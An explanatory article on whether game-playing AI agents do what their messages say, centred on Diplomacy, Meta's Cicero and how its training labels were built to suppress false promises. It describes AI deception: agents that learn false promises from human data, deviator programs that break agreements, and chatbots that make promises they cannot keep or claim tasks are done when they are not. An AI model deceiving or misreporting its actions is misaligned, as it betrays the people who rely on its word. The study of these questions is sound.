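# Consistency between stated intentions and later actions in game-playing AI agents

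## Games where players talk before they act

A game-playing AI agent's actions are consistent with its stated intentions when it does what its messages said it would do. The question comes up in games where players discuss their moves before acting but remain free to make any move they like. Much of the technical work concerns Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, and especially Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary written English.

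### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each play one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player can keep one army or fleet for each centre they control. Whoever reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. More often, the game ends in an agreed draw or at a fixed date, when a scoring system divides the points. There are no dice, and chance only decides who plays which power.

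Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the seven players have 30 minutes to talk before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They may talk privately in small groups and say anything they wish, and neither spoken promises nor written agreements are binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units. An order makes a unit hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if the unit is a fleet, carry an army across water. All the players reveal their orders at the same moment, so they have to settle their own orders before they find out whether anybody else has kept a promise.

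Players need each other because of the support order. All units are equally strong and a region has room for only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. Each supporting unit adds one to the strength of the attack. In a worked example from the rulebook, a German army sits in Burgundy. A French army attacks it from Marseilles, and a second French army supports the attack from Gascony (written "A Gas S A Mar–Bur"). The attack has a strength of two against the defender's one, so the German army must retreat.

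Now suppose there is no army in Gascony and the English player has an army in Picardy, which borders both Burgundy and Paris. Players may support one another's units, so the French player asks for "A Pic S A Mar–Bur" and the English player agrees. If the English player writes that order, the French army takes Burgundy. But a supporting unit can't move that turn, so a French player who believes the promise also believes that Paris can safely be left empty. If the English player writes "A Pic–Par" instead, the English army enters Paris unopposed, and the French attack on Burgundy fails because it is one unit against one. If this happens in an autumn turn, Paris becomes an English supply centre. However, the English player will want somebody's support the next year, and the French player can tell the other five players about the broken promise.

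A support order also counts only if it names the exact move that the supported unit makes. An army that supports Munich into Silesia achieves nothing if the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia. Allies therefore have to tell each other the specific orders for specific units, and a message that names the wrong region can ruin a joint plan as thoroughly as a lie can. An agent whose messages do not match its orders is a bad ally even if it never meant to deceive anyone.

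### Cheap talk

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". A promise in Diplomacy fits this description during negotiation, but players can check whether it was kept once the orders are revealed. This is why researchers can count broken promises in the game.

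The messages in these games are cheap talk, meaning that they affect scores only indirectly, when the listener acts on them. According to Farrell and Rabin, whether the listener should act on a message depends on two properties. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. If two friends want to eat together and one announces which restaurant she is going to, her message has both properties. She gains nothing by misleading her friend, and she has a reason to go to that restaurant once he is on his way there. The English promise in the Burgundy example has neither property. The English player wants the French player to believe it whatever the English orders are, and has a reason to break it once the French player believes it and leaves Paris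 open.

Many promises between allies fall somewhere in between, and theorists disagree about them. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag wants to do the same. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other to believe the message, because that leaves more rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message is therefore no evidence of what the hunter will do. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would help a good deal in getting both to hunt stag, and they remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. An alliance in Diplomacy resembles the stag hunt, because both allies gain while it lasts and each wants the other's trust even on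 the turn they plan to break it.

Chess players have nothing useful to tell each other about their intentions, because chess is a two-player *zero-sum* game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Information that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so the listener has no reason to trust it. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states formally that messages in a zero-sum game are uninformative in every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own). Poker players do bluff, but they do it with bets, and a failed bluff costs money. Diplomacy is also zero-sum across all seven players, but any two of them can both gain at the expense of the other five, so they can have reason to tell each other the truth.

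### How programs learn to play

A game-playing program needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. One way to get a policy is *imitation learning*, in which the program predicts what human players did at each point in recorded games and adjusts itself to fit the records as closely as it can. A *language model* applies the same idea to text. It learns to predict the next word from a very large body of writing, and it writes by predicting one word after another. A language model trained on the messages of Diplomacy players will write messages like theirs.

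A model trained to imitate human players also learns to send false messages, because human players lie. When someone who is about to attack writes "I'll support you", the record pairs a friendly message with a hostile order, and a model that learns what people say in that position learns to send the friendly message. It can do this without any motive to deceive. Such records also contain little honest talk about hostile plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes Cicero, points out that people in adversarial situations may rarely state their intent honestly.

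Imitation also makes a program easy to deceive. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the agent, gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" when there was no such agreement. In records of human games, such messages appear only after a real agreement, so a program that relies on imitation alone might well move out of Paris, even where that is a plain blunder.

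The other common method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the program tries actions, receives a reward such as a win or points, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward. In *self-play*, the program practises against copies of itself, often over millions of games. This works extremely well for chess and Go. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play algorithms will, with enough computing power, reach a policy that no opponent can beat on average.

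That guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate, and the reason is clearest in language. Copies of one program that learn together can settle on any code. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. This works as well as plain English as long as the employer knows the code. Self-play likewise rewards a private code and plain English equally, so the reward doesn't keep the program's messages readable to people. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained by self-play did well at their task while their language became uninterpretable. The drift affects moves too. In Diplomacy without talk, a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in the two-player version did poorly in games with several humans because it had learned a policy at odds with what human allies expect.

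A *planner* is the part of an agent that predicts the other players' actions and uses those predictions to choose the agent's own. It can start from an imitation model's prediction of what people will do, but reject a likely move that looks bad. In the Paris example, it would compare what the agent stands to gain by leaving and by staying.

### Cicero

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people long thought Diplomacy was out of reach for AI because success depends on social coordination as much as tactics. Early programs negotiated using fixed codes to propose alliances or orders. The first neural network agents played only the silent variant, known as no-press or gunboat Diplomacy. Cicero played the full game, negotiating in free text.

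Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, has a dialogue model, a planner and message filters. The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), already trained on internet text. Meta then trained it further on games from the website webDiplomacy.net. The company had obtained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, for a total of 12,901,662 messages between players.

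With that training alone, the model could only have imitated the people in the records. So the researchers gave it an extra input called an *intent*, which is a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Training the model to use intents required one for every message in the data. The researchers generated these automatically, using a method meant to keep the players' lies out of them.

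During a game, the intents come from the planner. It predicts the other players' orders from the board and the conversations so far, then picks the orders it expects to give Cicero the best result against those predictions. It judges results using an estimate learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The self-play makes the agent strong, and the penalty keeps it playing in a way human allies can work with.

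For this turn, Cicero's own half of the intent is the action it currently plans to take. The game doesn't require this, and a program could plan an attack while giving its dialogue model friendly orders to talk about. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real plan maximises Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, but risks telling an enemy where it will attack. Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and it submits the last orders it computed. The filters block messages that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

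Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 people, who did not know that one of the players in their game was a program. Meta told them afterwards. The games stopped at the end of game year 1908, and each player's share of the points depended on the square of the number of centres they held. The seven shares add up to 100%, so an average player gets about 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

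The researchers wrote that they had reached this level by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, in a game where dishonesty is common. The score measures how well Cicero played, not how honest or helpful it was, and an agent can do well at Diplomacy by lying or saying very little. A 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), attributed Cicero's success mainly to superior strategy, so its dialogue may deserve only some of the credit. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves report that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They suspect that the other players tolerated these because time was short and because people sometimes make similar mistakes.

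General language models now play such games through prompts, without training for the game. In the system that Duffy and colleagues built, the model receives a text description of the board, writes messages to the other players, and then writes its orders. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models exchanged messages of eight or nine words before each round of a simpler game. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models compete at Blood on the Clocktower, a game of secret teams in which one side survives by bluffing.

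## What it means for a message to match an action

At the start of a game of Diplomacy, France has a fleet in Brest and England has one in London. Either fleet can move into the English Channel, and a French fleet there could attack London on the next turn. Suppose the French player writes to the English player, "I'll keep my fleet out of the English Channel." An English player who believes this can send the London fleet to the North Sea. The French player can keep the promise by sending the fleet to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean ("F Bre–MAO"), or break it by sending the fleet into the Channel ("F Bre–ENG").

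The French player's message, their plan when they send it, their plan when orders are due, and their action are four separate things. A plan is the action the player has selected and would take if nothing changed, and it may change between the message and the deadline. The action is the orders they submit. It normally matches the plan at the deadline, although people sometimes write down the wrong order.

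### Sincerity and follow-through

A message is *sincere* if it matches the sender's plan at the moment of sending. The sender *follows through* if their action matches the message. Each can hold without the other:

| French plan when the message is sent | French plan when orders are due | French order | Sincere? | Follow-through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stay out | F Bre–MAO | Yes | Yes |
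| Stay out | Enter | F Bre–ENG | Yes | No |
| Enter | Stay out | F Bre–MAO | No | Yes |
| Enter | Enter | F Bre–ENG | No | No |

The English player sees the message and the order but neither plan. According to Bergstra (2013), in *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*, someone who receives a promise works out what to expect, decides which observations would show whether it was kept, and adjusts their trust in the other party accordingly. In the Channel example, the only such observation is where the French fleet tries to go, so a French player who lied and then changed their mind earns as much trust as one who meant the message all along.

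France's promise not to send a fleet into the Channel rules out some orders without specifying which to give, and it doesn't restrict the French armies in Paris and Marseilles. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) provides a convenient notation for this, though its programs make agreements through a fixed protocol instead of in English. An agreement limits a player to a subset R of the set A of all possible actions, and any action outside R violates it. For the Channel promise, R contains every set of French orders that sends no fleet into the Channel. The message is sincere if p, the French plan when the message is sent, is in R, and the French player follows through if a, the action taken, is in R.

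Writers use the word "commitment" in two different senses. *A static theory of promises* (2008) defines a promise as an intention that an agent announces, and a commitment as an intention that it plans to carry out. Most work on Diplomacy uses "commitment" for what a player *says* they will do, and the phrase "broken commitment" below follows that usage.

### Hard cases

Suppose the French player promises to stay out of the Channel and means it. Just before the deadline, Germany warns them that England is about to move in, so they break the promise and send their fleet there first. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, report a similar case from their games between people and Cicero. The researchers asked the human players to mark each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral. When Germany asked a French player whether they could keep Burgundy clear,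 the player agreed, marked the reply as true, and then moved into Burgundy. The researchers conclude that people are sometimes honest at first and decide later to break their word. They also warn that players' marks are not always correct, so the mark is good evidence of the French player's plan but not proof.

A lie can also come true. Suppose the French player plans to enter the Channel and sends the promise so that England will leave it open. Then Italy attacks from the south, and the French fleet has to go to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to help. The French player has done what it promised, but the message was still insincere. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) tested definitions of lying against the judgements of ordinary speakers and found evidence against the idea that a lie must be false.

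Sometimes a player has no plan. The French player may promise to stay out just to end the conversation, before thinking about the fleet. The promise isn't sincere, because it matches no plan, but it also isn't a standard lie, in which the speaker believes the opposite of what they say. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) defines an honest statement as one the speaker believes, whether or not it is true, but its model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither the statement nor its opposite.

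Vague promises raise a different problem, because it is unclear which orders they permit. If the French player writes "Let's work together this year" to England, moving into the Channel looks like a breach, but taking Belgium, which England may also want, is harder to judge. Sincerity can be easier to settle than follow-through here, because a player already planning to attack London is plainly insincere. In one game that Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded, Turkey proposed an alliance and Italy, played by a person, answered, "Of course!" The Italian player was deceiving Turkey, but the researchers' software could not detect it because the reply contained no move to check. The researchers found that people often lie about relationships, so checking only specific moves misses a common kind of lie.

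The actions a conditional promise permits depend on whether its condition is met. If the French player writes, "I'll stay out if you stay out," and the English fleet enters, the French fleet may enter too. But the players write their orders at the same time, so the French player has to guess what England will do. If they wrongly expect England to enter and send their own fleet in, they break the promise while believing the move was allowed. Sincerity is also harder to test, because it depends on what the French player would have planned if they had expected England to stay out. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) treats a conditional promise as incomplete unless an agent also promises that the condition will hold, which here would require England to promise to stay out.

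Conditional promises also cause errors in automatic checks. In another game from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Italy told Turkey, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged," where "that" meant retreating to Budapest. The software classified this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy didn't go there.

An order can also fail on the board. If the French and English fleets both try to enter the Channel without support, neither gets in. The French fleet ends the turn in Brest, just as it would have if the French player had kept the promise by holding. The French player still broke the promise, because the action is the order, which the player controls, and not its result, which also depends on other players. Kramár and colleagues also count attempts as violations of their peace agreements when a player tries to move into the other player's territory. Likewise,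 a player who promises a move and orders it has followed through, even if the move is blocked.

### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

The French player can always keep the promise to stay out of the Channel, since nothing forces the fleet to go there. But some promises are impossible to keep from the start. For example, a fleet in Brest can't support an English attack on Norway, because a unit can only support an attack on a region it could move to itself.

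*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that chatbots cannot keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may say, "I will remind you tomorrow," but it won't be running tomorrow unless the user happens to write again. The paper defines a commitment as an action that a *debtor* owes a *creditor* once a condition holds, within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. The commitment is *empty* if the agent cannot carry out the action with the tools it has and at the times it runs.

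This can happen in three ways. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the job, as when it promises to email a summary but cannot send email. The impossible support for Norway is the equivalent in Diplomacy. In a temporal failure, the agent won't be running at the right time. For example, a language-model agent that runs once per round of negotiation might promise to write the moment Germany replies. In an agentive failure, somebody else would have to act and the agent cannot arrange it, as when France promises that *Germany* will stay out of the North Sea.

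Unlike a broken promise, an empty commitment is one the agent already can't keep when it makes it. Anyone who knows the agent's tools and when it runs can identify one from a single reply, without knowing the agent's plan or waiting to see what it does. The definition doesn't depend on sincerity, since an agent may fully intend to send the reminder but be wrong about what it can do.

Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses failed: 37.2% contained an empty commitment, and 8.7% claimed that something was already done when it wasn't. The software that labelled the responses flagged too many failures, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. The uncorrected rate was 51.7% for requests the researchers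 wrote from templates and 26.2% for requests they took from real voice-assistant commands. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. That model also judged the responses, including its own.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool cut their failure rate to 14.8%. Some still promised a reminder without setting one, which happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details. These broken promises are more like the ones in Diplomacy, because the model could have acted and didn't.

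Telling the models plainly what they could and couldn't do between messages lowered the failure rate without tools to 25.0% but did not change the rate with a scheduler. Having the model rewrite each reply that the software flagged cut failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 with a scheduler. The rewrites made the words match the action but never added the missing call, so the user was better informed but still had no reminder.

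### Definitions that compare words with actions

Researchers who want to count broken promises need a definition that they can apply to game records. Wongkamjan and colleagues take each action that a player says they will do and check whether it is among that player's final orders. If a is the stated action and F is the set of final orders, then

BC = 1 if a ∉ F, and BC = 0 otherwise,

where BC stands for "broken commitment". Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as stating the action oneself. If the French player had promised "F Bre–MAO" and ordered "F Bre–ENG", BC would be 1.

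As written, the formula suits promises to do something better than promises not to. A promise to stay out of the Channel has no matching order, so someone must first work out which orders would keep or break it. The formula also doesn't account for conditions, later messages that withdraw the promise, or the reason an order is missing. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake. In one of their examples, a German player agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark instead, to defend against France, without telling England. In the terms used here, the message was sincere but the player did not follow through. The researchers still class this as deception, even if the player meant no harm, because England may act on a belief that is no longer true.

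*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler rule. Each player publicly announces an action, then privately chooses one, and *lies* if the two differ. The rule works because each player in these games makes a single choice, such as how many fish to catch. It would be too strict for Diplomacy, where a player gives orders to many units and usually makes promises about only one or two.

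They sort these lies by their consequences, assuming everyone else does what they announced. A lie is *win-win* if it benefits the liar without harming the group, *selfish* if it benefits the liar and harms the group, and *altruistic* if it benefits the group but not the liar. All other lies are *sabotaging*. In one game, each player has five tokens and may put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If three players all announce they will put in everything, each can expect 7.5 tokens. A player who then puts in nothing gets 10 while the others get 5, which makes the lie selfish.

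The categories describe a lie's result, whatever the player's motive. In a fishing game, three players can take up to nine fish in total. If they take more, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If all three announce a catch of three but one takes four, that player's lie counts as sabotaging, even if the player only made an arithmetic mistake.

The word "lie" overstates what this rule measures. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, which means that a model that broke a promise had not chosen to make it. The announcement didn't reflect a plan, so there was no sincerity to measure.

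Both definitions use only the recorded message and action, so applying them doesn't require finding out what the agent was thinking. For the same reason, neither distinguishes a lie from a change of plan. A French player who planned all along to enter the Channel and one who decided to enter only after Germany's warning sent the same message and gave the same order, so any rule based only on the message and action must treat them alike. Such a rule also does not identify a player who lied about staying out but whose fleet ends up in the Mid-Atlantic Ocean.

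Two programs built by Kramár and colleagues break agreements for different reasons. The Simple Deviator accepts an agreement and then chooses its action as if the agreement did not exist. The Conditional Deviator looks for the action that gives it the best result if the other player keeps the agreement. Only the Conditional Deviator takes advantage of the other player's trust, but when the two programs make the same forbidden move, the record looks the same.

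For many purposes, it is enough to check whether a player kept its commitments. An ally who has left London undefended suffers equally whether the player lied or later changed its mind, and the same test works for people and programs without any dispute about what a program believes. The test becomes a problem when someone reads a rate of broken commitments as a rate of lying.

### Definitions that include plans and intentions

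Philosophers have mostly defined sincerity by what the speaker intends. Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) treats promising as an act people perform by speaking, under rules that make certain words count as a promise, much as the rules of football make certain plays count as a touchdown. Ogleznev's *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* lists the conditions: the speaker must describe a future act of their own, the hearer must want it, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle's *sincerity condition* is that the speaker intends to perform the act. A further rule, given in the lecture summary *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, makes the words count as taking on an obligation.

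Searle's sincerity condition concerns only the moment of speaking. Marsili extends it to count a promise as insincere if the speaker either does not intend to do the act or believes they won't. The belief condition matters for agents that keep revising their plans. A French player might promise to stay out of the Channel, and plan to, while expecting Germany to talk them into entering. The promise matches the plan, but it is insincere by Marsili's definition.

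Philosophers disagree about whether an insincere promise is a lie. J. L. Austin once held that it is misleading and wrong but not a lie, because someone who says "I promise" really is promising. Marsili replies that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, and that this assertion can be a lie. The dispute hardly affects the Channel message, which simply says what the fleet will do.

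In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define an honest commitment as one that is honest when the agent makes it and that the agent later upholds. Only the top row of the table meets both conditions. They call it premeditated deception when the agent never meant to keep its promise, and betrayal when the agent later breaks it. But their definition makes no exception for an agent that has a good reason to break its promise. A French player who enters the Channel because England is about to attack has failed to make an honest commitment, even if the original message was sincere. Meeting both conditions may not be enough for honesty either, since a sincere speaker can still mislead, as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) points out.

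Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. This avoids the question of what an AI system believes or wants. But the definition describes a pattern of behaviour, so it can't be used to determine whether a single message was deceptive.

A more formal approach makes belief and intention testable through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out definitions from earlier work by Ward and others that use *structural causal games*. These are diagrams of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that it was false. An agent *intends* to cause an outcome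 if the outcome is what makes its policy worth choosing: were the outcome guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to another policy. One agent *deceives* another about a statement if

1. it intentionally causes the other's decision,
2. the other believes the statement and the statement is false, and
3. it does not believe the statement itself.

In one small war game, a defender is strong with a probability of 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender gets two points if it isn't attacked and one point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat.

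A weak defender gets two points if it defends, because it avoids an attack, and one point if it retreats, because it is attacked. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and collect all three points. So it defends in order to prevent the attack, which is the intention the definition requires. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong and would attack if it could see that the defender was weak, so it has a false belief. The defender does not share that belief, so all three conditions hold. No one has sent a message, so the definition also covers deception without words.

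In the Channel example, the French player says their fleet will stay out. If they say this to draw the London fleet away and then attack, all three conditions can be met. If the English player doesn't believe the message, it is a failed lie, not deception. If the French fleet does stay out, the English player's belief about the fleet was true, although they may still have been deceived about the French plan. The war game has only one time step, so a player can't make a sincere promise and later change their mind. To cover that case, one would have to ask what the French player believed when they sent the message.

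This approach requires no access to an agent's inner workings, but it does require knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which a record of one game cannot show. Sahbane and colleagues check every possible setting of their small games and warn that this might become intractable in larger ones. Diplomacy, for example, has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions per turn, according to Kramár and colleagues. However, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that a related definition of intention can be used to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour.

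An agent with a planner provides more direct evidence of its intentions, because researchers can save its planned orders whenever it sends a message. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents this way and asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. A person's entry may be out of date by the time they make a promise. A language-model agent that writes its messages before choosing its orders may have no recorded plan.

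## Training data that link words to the actions they describe

Records of human Diplomacy games contain the players' messages and orders, but not what the players were planning when they wrote each message. Cicero's dialogue model could only learn to write messages from an intent if every message in its training data came with one, so the researchers at Meta had to work out afterwards which orders each of almost 13 million messages was about.

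### Labels taken from the orders played

The simplest label for a message is the orders the two players gave at the end of the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues rejected it because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after later messages, in which case the sender's order isn't the one the message describes.

If researchers label training messages with the orders their senders played, a dialogue model can learn to lie about an agent's plans. In a hypothetical set of 100 game turns, the French player moves the fleet in Brest into the English Channel and sends England one message each turn. The player promises to stay out in 40 of the messages, openly announces the move in 5, and writes about something else, such as Belgium, in 55. All 100 messages get the label "F Bre–ENG", so a model trained on them learns that a player about to enter the Channel promises not to 40% of the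 time. When the finished agent plans to enter the Channel and passes that plan to its dialogue model, the model will deny the attack in about 40% of its messages, even if the agent gives it only real plans.

Suppose the researchers instead label each message with the orders it describes. The 40 promises then get a label such as "F Bre–MAO", and only 60 messages keep the label "F Bre–ENG" (assuming that the messages about other things keep theirs):

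| French message to England | Labelled "F Bre–ENG" when labels follow the orders played | Labelled "F Bre–ENG" when labels follow the message |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to stay out | 40 | 0 |
| Openly announces the move | 5 | 5 |
| Is about something else | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Share that are false promises | 40% | 0% |

The 40 broken promises are still useful alongside the messages of French players who promised to stay out and did. A false promise reads just like a true one, so both are equally good examples of how people make that promise. The message gets the label "F Bre–MAO" whether the player lied from the start or changed plans later.

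Labelling errors reintroduce some of the false promises. If 4 of the 40 promises kept the label "F Bre–ENG", false promises would make up 4 of the 64 messages with that label, or about 6%.

### Finding the turns in which someone probably lied

Meta had 13 million messages, too many to label by hand, so it trained an *intent model* to label them. The model predicts players' orders from the board and their conversations. It was trained on human games, where its predictions could be checked against the orders people gave. But lies can also cause this model to mislabel messages. If French players often promise to stay out of the Channel and then enter it, the model learns that the promise comes before an attack, and it will label the promise "F Bre–ENG", the order to move the fleet from Brest into the Channel.

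The researchers therefore tried to remove turns in which somebody had lied. They had no examples of known lies with which to train a detector, so they made use of the fact that people complain when they find out. As Bakhtin and colleagues explain in their supplement, they took a dialogue model and calculated how likely it was that some player would begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". That model had trained without intents, which did not exist yet. The *lie score* of a turn is

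L(sₜ, Dₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ∑ₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ),

where the sum runs over every message m in a set M of complaints. Dₜ is what the players wrote in turn t, and sₜ is the state of the game in that turn. By the next state, sₜ₊₁, all the players have seen one another's orders. Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ) is the probability that player i now sends the complaint m to player j. The researchers add up these probabilities for each pair of players, and the highest total is the turn's score.

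For example, suppose M contains only two complaints and the French fleet has just entered the Channel after France promised to keep it out. The model gives a probability of 0.0003 that England sends France the first complaint and 0.0002 that it sends the second. If the total for every other pair of players is lower, the turn scores 0.0005. The probabilities are tiny because the English player could write so many other things. Only the ranking of turns matters, since the researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which they call a "truthful" subset.

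A turn can score highly even if the English player never complained, because other players in similar positions did. The score also doesn't separate lies from changes of plan, since a victim who sees a French fleet in the Channel is likely to complain in either case. It therefore detects broken commitments more than insincerity. That suits its purpose, because a turn in which the French player honestly changed their mind would teach the intent model the same false link between words and actions as a lie would.

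The cut can help even if it misses most of the lies. Suppose French players in this position promised to stay out 70 times, breaking the promise 40 times and keeping it 30 times. A model that predicts the most likely order after the promise will predict "F Bre–ENG" and mislabel all 70 messages. If the cut removes 15 of the broken promises, 25 remain against 30 kept ones. The most likely order is then one that keeps the fleet out, so the model labels all 70 messages correctly. The real model learned from many positions at once and would not switch so neatly, but the cut only has to make kept promises more common than broken ones.

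### Labelling every message

Once trained, the intent model labelled every message in the dialogue model's training data. For each label, the researchers showed it the conversation only up to that message, so that later messages couldn't reveal a change of plan. Then they added an invented message from each player to the other, both reading "I've entered those orders."

These additions make the model treat whatever the last message proposed as agreed. In an example from the paper, England asks France, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?", offering its North Sea fleet's support to a French army in Belgium. The question commits neither country to anything, but with the invented agreement after it, the intent model labels it with an English order to support Belgium and a French order to hold there. France then replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England writes, "Alright i'll support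 you in". This message names no unit or region, but the model labels it with an English order to support the move from Belgium to Holland and the French order to make that move.

The invented messages work because imitation models tend to treat any mention of an agreement as true, as in the earlier example about Paris. In a similar example from Bakhtin and colleagues, a model gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for an agreement that didn't exist, the model instead predicted a convoy to Belgium, with a probability of 85%. This tendency is a weakness during a game, but for labelling, the researchers wanted a model whose predictions assume that players mean what they say.

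The intent model predicted the sender's orders from every message the sender had written or received up to that point. It predicted the recipient's orders only from the messages between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else. The recipient's half of the label is therefore what the recipient would do if they went along with the sender, even if they were secretly working with a third player.

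The sender's half could be wrong when a player makes opposite promises to two people. For example, the French player might tell Germany, "I'm taking the Channel," and a minute later promise England to stay out. The intent model reads both messages when it labels the promise to England. The invented agreement with England should make the model more likely to predict that France will stay out, but the message to Germany is evidence that France will attack.

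The finished labels cover the current turn and continue through the next turn in which units move. The dialogue model learned to predict each human message from the conversation, the board, the label, and details such as the sender's rating. In one training example from the supplement, the label describes a Turkish fleet moving from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea with the support of an Austrian fleet in Greece. The message the model must predict begins, "i want you to support me into the ION".

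### Deceptive messages stay in the dialogue model's data

Meta excluded deceptive messages only from the training data for Cicero's intent model, but some accounts describe this step as applying to the whole agent, as if Cicero had learned to talk from only honest messages. Park and colleagues write that the company trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the dataset, and according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the researchers "explicitly excluded deceptive training data".

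According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, the researchers set aside 20,563 messages for validation and trained the dialogue model on all the rest. The 5% cut applied to the training data of the intent model, which Cicero doesn't use during games. The intent model then labelled all the messages, including those from turns left out of its own training. *AI Finds A Way* more accurately describes Cicero as trained not to communicate false plans, since the labels were meant to produce that result.

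The dialogue model was trained on many lies and can write the same sentences, but the labels affect when it writes them. Given the intent "F Bre–MAO", it may well write a promise to England to stay out of the Channel, in words it learned partly from people who were about to attack. It would write the same promise if it were given that intent while the agent was planning to enter the Channel. Accurate labels teach the model to describe the plan it receives, and whether that is the agent's real plan depends on the rest of the program.

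### How well the labels fit the messages

To test the labels, the researchers took 194 messages and marked by hand the orders that each one described. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the right answer is "A Mun–Bur". They counted a prediction as correct if it contained the marked orders. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above:

| Intent model | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 77% |
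| Started from a model that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Invented agreement messages added | 93% |
| Trained on the "truthful" subset | 97% |

Removing likely lies from the training data raised the score by four percentage points, or about eight messages. The invented agreements and familiarity with how Diplomacy players write each made a bigger difference. However, the researchers removed the likely lies last, when few errors were left to fix, so this step might have contributed more on its own. The test also doesn't specifically measure how well the intent model handles deceptive messages, where removing lies should matter most. Because most messages are honest, a model could score well overall and still mislabel many of the false promises.

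The sample was small, and the people who marked it had also designed the method. Even if the messages were a random sample, 97% of 194 would be compatible with a true rate from about 93% to 99%. Orders are also easier to mark in a message like the one about Munich than in "Let's work together this year", so a high score on messages with definite orders is weak evidence of accuracy on vague ones.

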